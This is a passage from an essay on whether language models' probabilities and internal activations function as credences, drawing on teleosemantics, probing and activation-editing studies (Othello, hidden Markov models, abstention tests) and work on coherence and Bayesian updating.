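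- *Replaced.* The same grading gives answer probabilities the job of getting correct answers written. As with Play-Doh, the makers have altered the product to suit a new use.

A function can be lost and replaced at the same time, as when the penguin's wing lost the function of flight and gained that of swimming. This affects how we should describe an overconfident model. If its answer probabilities still have the function of matching frequencies, their overconfidence is a failure to perform it. If grading has replaced that function, a probability of 0.99 for an answer that is right 70% of the time may be performing its new function well, and it misleads only people who read it as a forecast. A calibration test would give the same result in both cases.

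Researchers could distinguish the cases by deliberately distorting the probabilities and then continuing the training. If they doubled the odds of the model's most probable answer to each question, log loss would push the odds back down, while right-or-wrong grading would leave them unchanged or raise them further. If training tended to correct the distortion, that would be good evidence that the current stage still maintains the old function.

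Grading answers as right or wrong stops the output probabilities from being good forecasts, but it could strengthen the case that an internal state has the function of tracking the facts. In the earlier example, a network used an internal quantity *t*, which stood for which city is Australia's capital, to predict what both careful and careless authors would write. During pretraining, *t* might equally have recorded what careful authors say, rather than which city is the capital. This grading rewards the network when *t* is right about the capital, provided that the answers used for grading are true, and it removes the need to imitate careless authors.

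If developers then score the model's stated confidence during training, that figure acquires its own function. One model might therefore have an answer probability that training no longer keeps calibrated, an internal quantity that training has selected for tracking the facts, and a written percentage that training has selected for accurately predicting whether the answer is correct.

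## Finding whether the network uses the number as a credence

On Millikan's theory, a representation needs a consumer, meaning something that uses it. Functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, sets a similar condition. For a functionalist, a credence in rain is roughly a state that gets stronger when dark clouds appear and makes its owner more willing to cancel a picnic. A printed rain forecast is not a credence on either theory, because the paper does not use the number. Likewise, even perfect scores in training would not make a model's number a credence unless something also used it as one.

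### What the sampler does with a probability

The program that most obviously uses a model's token probabilities is the sampler, which picks each token when the model writes. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3, then at a temperature of 1 the sampler picks "Sydney" about three times in ten. But someone who is 70% confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia says "Canberra" every time, perhaps adding that they aren't sure.

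How people act on a credence also depends on the stakes. Suppose carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1 and getting soaked is a loss of 10. With a credence of 0.2 in rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 2, so it makes sense to carry it every day even though rain is unlikely. Someone who acted like the sampler would carry it on a random one day in five, for an average loss of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8, compared with 1 for carrying it every day.

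At a temperature of 0, the sampler always picks the most probable token, whether its probability is 0.7 or 0.99. This looks more like a decision, but the stakes don't affect its choice at any temperature.

People sometimes behave like the sampler. When they repeatedly guess which of two lights will come on, many choose each light about as often as they have seen it come on. We still credit them with credences because they also do other things, such as paying more for a bet on the likelier light, while the sampler does nothing else with the number.

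Other software could use the same number more like the way a believer uses a credence. For example, a medical program might show a model's answer only if its probability is above 0.95, with a higher threshold for riskier drugs, and send all other questions to a doctor. The number would then guide the behaviour of the whole system, but we would learn little about whether the network itself uses it as a credence.

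The output probabilities don't go back into the network. Once the sampler has written "Sydney", the network receives only that token, whether its probability was 0.3 or 0.9. But the activations that produced the probability remain available at later tokens. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that information in these networks flows from earlier tokens to later ones. If a network uses anything as a credence, it is probably among those activations.

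### Four criteria for an internal belief

Economists can measure people's credences by offering them bets or paying them according to a proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works for a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can read and edit all its activations. They often read them with a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict some feature from the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for judging whether a probe has found something like a belief.

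| Criterion | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The quantity is mostly high for truths and low for falsehoods | Score it on settled facts that the model should know, using a strictly proper rule if it comes in degrees |
| Coherence | It roughly obeys the laws of probability and survives rewording | Compare a claim with its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other claims |
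| Uniformity | One way of reading it works on every subject | Train a probe on claims about cities and try it on claims about plants |
| Use | The network relies on it, as a believer would, to produce its output | Edit it and see whether the output changes to match |

Accuracy is a weak test by itself, because many other properties correlate with truth on settled facts. A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect whether most people believe a statement, or whether it is easy to check online. Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to detect truth. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to one set of common facts, the probes' accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

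Coherence can be tested without knowing the facts. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, the property of being believed by most people is also fairly coherent, so Herrmann and Levinstein don't think coherence is enough either.

They present uniformity as partly a matter of convenience, since researchers have little use for a belief they can't find on a new subject. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern distinguishing true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative statements, which is some evidence against a strong form of uniformity. But a network could store its credences about cities and plants in different ways and still have both, so failing this criterion is not a good reason to deny that it has credences.

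Use is the most important criterion in consumer-based theories and functionalism. Marks and Tegmark tested for it by asking a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true, then editing the activations that seemed to mark it as true. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a practical case in which a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If editing its belief that umbrellas keep people dry makes it recommend a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the model uses the belief.

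These edits replace true with false, but testing for a degree of belief requires finer edits. If a quantity is a credence, raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 should make the model accept a bet worth taking only above 0.7, but not one worth taking only above 0.9.

### Editing a board that the network never saw

The clearest example of use is an eight-layer Othello-playing network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

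The probes that had read the board accurately from the trained network got about 26% of squares wrong on an untrained one, so their success depended on the network's training. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a successful probe doesn't prove that the network represents the board, because the probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from that list.

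To rule this out, Li and colleagues edited the activations from a middle layer through the last until the probe's output indicated a different state for one square. They then took as many of the network's top moves as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. In 1,000 positions from ordinary play, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 such errors when compared with the edited board, and its predictions after the edit averaged 0.12. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

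*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the board's layout, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that used no labelled examples.

None of this shows a degree of belief, however. Since the moves determine the board, a perfect record of the board would leave no uncertainty about any square. The network's output probabilities are spread out because, as *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) notes, each move in the training games was chosen uniformly from the valid moves. If there are ten valid moves, the best forecast gives each a probability of 0.1, even with no uncertainty about the board. A better test for credences would use a text whose source leaves the reader uncertain.

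### Probabilities of things the text doesn't mention

A hidden Markov model is a source of this kind. It moves at random between hidden states and produces a visible token at each step. For example, suppose the weather alternates between wet and dry spells. It rains on 80% of days in a wet spell and 20% of days in a dry one. Each night, the spell has a 10% chance of changing. A reader sees only a list of "rain" and "sun", and starts by giving each kind of spell a probability of 0.5.

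1. The first token is "rain". The probability of a wet spell rises to (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.
2. The spell may change overnight. The probability of a wet spell tomorrow is therefore 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74.
3. The probability that the next token is "rain" is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.64.

Repeating these steps gives the following table.

| Tokens so far | Probability that the next day is in a wet spell | Probability that the next token is "rain" |
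|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rain | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Rain, rain | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Rain, rain, sun | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Log loss scores only the last column. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues call the middle column a belief state, a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on text from hidden Markov models and looked for belief states in the activations. Their first source had three hidden states. Its possible belief states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle, and a linear formula recovered the same fractal from the network's activations. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which text.

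With some sources this result is ambiguous. In the weather example, the probability of "rain" is always 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability of a wet spell, so any network that encodes one also encodes the other. Shai and colleagues therefore used another source that repeatedly produces two random binary digits and then a third, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The first digit doesn't affect the probabilities for the second, but it is needed to predict the third. Belief states can therefore differ even when they give the same next-token probabilities, and the network kept these distinctions. Distances between its encodings of the 36 possible belief states closely matched the distances between the belief states themselves (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), and matched the distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31).

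This matters to the argument from training because it shows that log loss on tokens can produce graded probabilities of something other than the next token. The loss never scored those probabilities directly, but a network that discarded them would make worse predictions later. However, Shai and colleagues didn't edit the belief states, and they say they didn't directly test whether the network does Bayesian updating. Their sources also had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens.

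### The same test on ordinary language models

Later experiments provide some of the missing evidence of use. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) took six open language models and, without retraining them, gave them long strings of letters from 40 different hidden Markov models. After thousands of letters, the language models predicted the next one well. At the best layer, a linear probe explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the correct belief states.

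Balcells and colleagues then replaced the encoded belief state at the last ten letters with a different one. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the models' predictions shifted to what the new belief state implied, with accuracy close to that of an unedited model. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the models use the encoded belief state, which is graded in the way a credence is. But a belief state includes information about next-token probabilities, and they acknowledge that this information alone could explain the changed predictions.

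Llama 3.2 also adjusts its uncertainty sensibly. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave it a thousand random numbers with an average of 300, then switched to numbers with an average of 700. The average of its predictions moved quickly to the new value, while their spread widened, then took about 300 tokens to narrow again, as one would expect of a forecaster who notices a change. The activations for different averages lie along a curve, and edits that moved them in a straight line instead of along the curve produced predictions with far too much spread. So when an edit fails to change a model's behaviour properly, the edit itself may be the reason.

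*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) uses text closer to ordinary prose than letters and random numbers. One model wrote the text while a hidden variable with eight values subtly altered its word choices. A small transformer trained on this text learned to track the variable. A probe on the transformer identified the current value correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for a random guess. Much of this accuracy didn't depend on learning how the variable moved from one value to another, because a network trained on text in which the variable changed at random reached 52%. *Stories in Space* (2026) extends the idea to fiction, treating a model's state at each point in a story as a probability distribution over six emotions.

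### Confidence that guides a choice

Goldstein and Levinstein think that a system with internal representations also needs stable dispositions to act before it has beliefs. They find the evidence that language models have such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive. Deciding whether to answer a question is one of the simplest actions to test.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, on 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen answer, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. The models tended to abstain on questions where their earlier confidence had been low. In another test, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, and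 the models abstained more often when the threshold was higher. The same confidence can therefore lead to an answer under one threshold and an abstention under another, which is a kind of use that the sampler lacks.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues edited Gemma's activations. They calculated the average difference in activations between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. Adding this difference made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they chose the two groups partly by how likely the model was to abstain, with average probabilities of 0.12 and 0.27. The edit may therefore have directly changed an inclination to abstain, rather than a confidence on which that inclination depends.

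Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention, even after controlling for the answer's probability. Activations just before the answer contained more information than either number. So the best candidate for a credence in these models is probably an internal quantity that both numbers partly reflect. All four models had been through post-training, so we can't tell from this experiment whether pretraining alone would produce such a quantity.

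*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test of use that doesn't require access to the network. If a model's choices are based on the probabilities it states, then once we know those probabilities, we should learn nothing more about the facts from the choices. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 40% probability of being ill, but recommends a diagnostic test for only half of them. If 55% of that half turn out to be ill and only 25% of the rest, the choices contain information that isn't in the stated probability, so something else must have guided them. Passing the paper's test wouldn't prove that the stated probabilities caused the choices, since both could come from the same internal quantity.

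### Coherence and learning from evidence

A credence should also fit with other credences and change when evidence comes in. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, studied this in models they call rankers, which they trained from scratch on an artificial language. The language has 200 names and two relations that work like "before" and "after", so if *a* is before *b* and *b* is before *c*, *a* must be before *c*.

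Although every training text was consistent, the rankers' degrees of belief after pretraining were not. Betz and Richardson connect this with voting paradoxes, in which a group of consistent people reaches inconsistent majority verdicts. Training on log loss can produce a similar result when each text covers only some of the names. Suppose 90% of the texts that compare *a* with *b* put *a* first, 90% of those that compare *b* with *c* put *b* first, and 90% of those that compare *c* with *a* put *c* first. A perfect forecaster of these texts would give each claim a probability of 0.9, for a total of 2.7. These probabilities would be incoherent as credences about the order of the names, because at most two of the three claims can be true together, so coherent credences in them can't add up to more than 2.

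The rankers then generated texts expressing their own provisional beliefs and trained on those texts, which gradually made their degrees of belief more coherent. When Betz and Richardson introduced new evidence, rankers that continued this self-training updated their degrees of belief in related claims roughly as Bayesian rules require, while rankers that had stopped did worse. The coherence therefore came mainly from self-training, which rewards consistency with a ranker's own beliefs rather than accuracy.

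Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested how two older chatbots, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, respond to different kinds of evidence. The table gives average stated confidence and accuracy on a set of science questions.

| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.670 | 0.925 | 0.730 |
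| True | 0.943 | 0.841 | 0.986 | 0.915 |
| Irrelevant | 0.714 | 0.530 | 0.861 | 0.700 |
| Conflicting with the truth | 0.827 | 0.572 | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| True, with false sentences added | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.977 | 0.905 |

True evidence raised confidence, as it should. Irrelevant evidence lowered confidence, especially in GPT-3.5, though it should have made no difference. False sentences had little effect when the true ones were also present. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models don't consistently follow Bayesian principles.

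The results with irrelevant evidence count less against the models than they seem to, because the models answered afresh each time and then rated whatever answer they had given. A Bayesian rule compares credences in the same claim before and after the evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a passage about flat tyres leads to the answer "tire" to a question about cells, with a confidence of 0.1. GPT-3.5's accuracy also fell from 0.670 to 0.530 when the evidence was irrelevant, so some loss of confidence was appropriate. A stricter test would hold the answer fixed and compare its probability with and without the evidence.

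### A faulty credence or none at all

A number that fails such tests may still be a credence, but one that malfunctions. People's credences also break the laws of probability and shift with the wording of a question. Alternatively, the number may never have had the function of a credence, in which case failing the tests is not a malfunction.

Betz and Richardson choose the second explanation for the pretrained language models of their day. They take the models' inconsistency to show that the models had no beliefs at all. A teleosemanticist could reply that something can fail at its function and still have that function. But this reply works only if training preserved some internal quantity because it was accurate, since otherwise poor accuracy wouldn't be a malfunction.

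Several kinds of evidence can help to separate the two explanations:

- *A shared source.* If one quantity lies behind many outputs, there is at least something that could malfunction. In Smolin and Wilder's weaker models, the chance of acting rose with the inferred credence, but only weakly and noisily, whereas the strongest models came close to switching at a threshold. The weaker models look like poor users of a credence. If no single number had predicted their different outputs at all, it would have been more reasonable to say that they had none.
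- *A consistent distortion.* Suppose a model says that an event is 60% likely but refuses a bet at two to one that it will happen. If it reliably accepts such bets when it says 80% or more, its stated figures and its choices are connected, and only the scale is wrong. If its choices have no relation to its figures, the figures aren't the credences it acts on.
- *Conditions in which it works.* A quantity that responds to evidence and guides choices in short prompts, but not in very long ones, has a job that it sometimes fails to do.
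- *The effect of a repair.* If researchers correct the quantity and the model's choices improve, the fault was in the quantity. If nothing changes, the network probably wasn't using it, unless the edit was a clumsy one.

The pretrained rankers may or may not have had credences about the order of the names. A ranker might have computed a single order, with some uncertainty, but expressed it badly in its outputs. In that case its credences were faulty and self-training repaired them. Or it might have stored a separate frequency for each pair of names, and so had no credences about the order until self-training linked the pairs. Betz and Richardson measured only the rankers' predictions, which fit both descriptions. Finding out which is right would require editing the activations.
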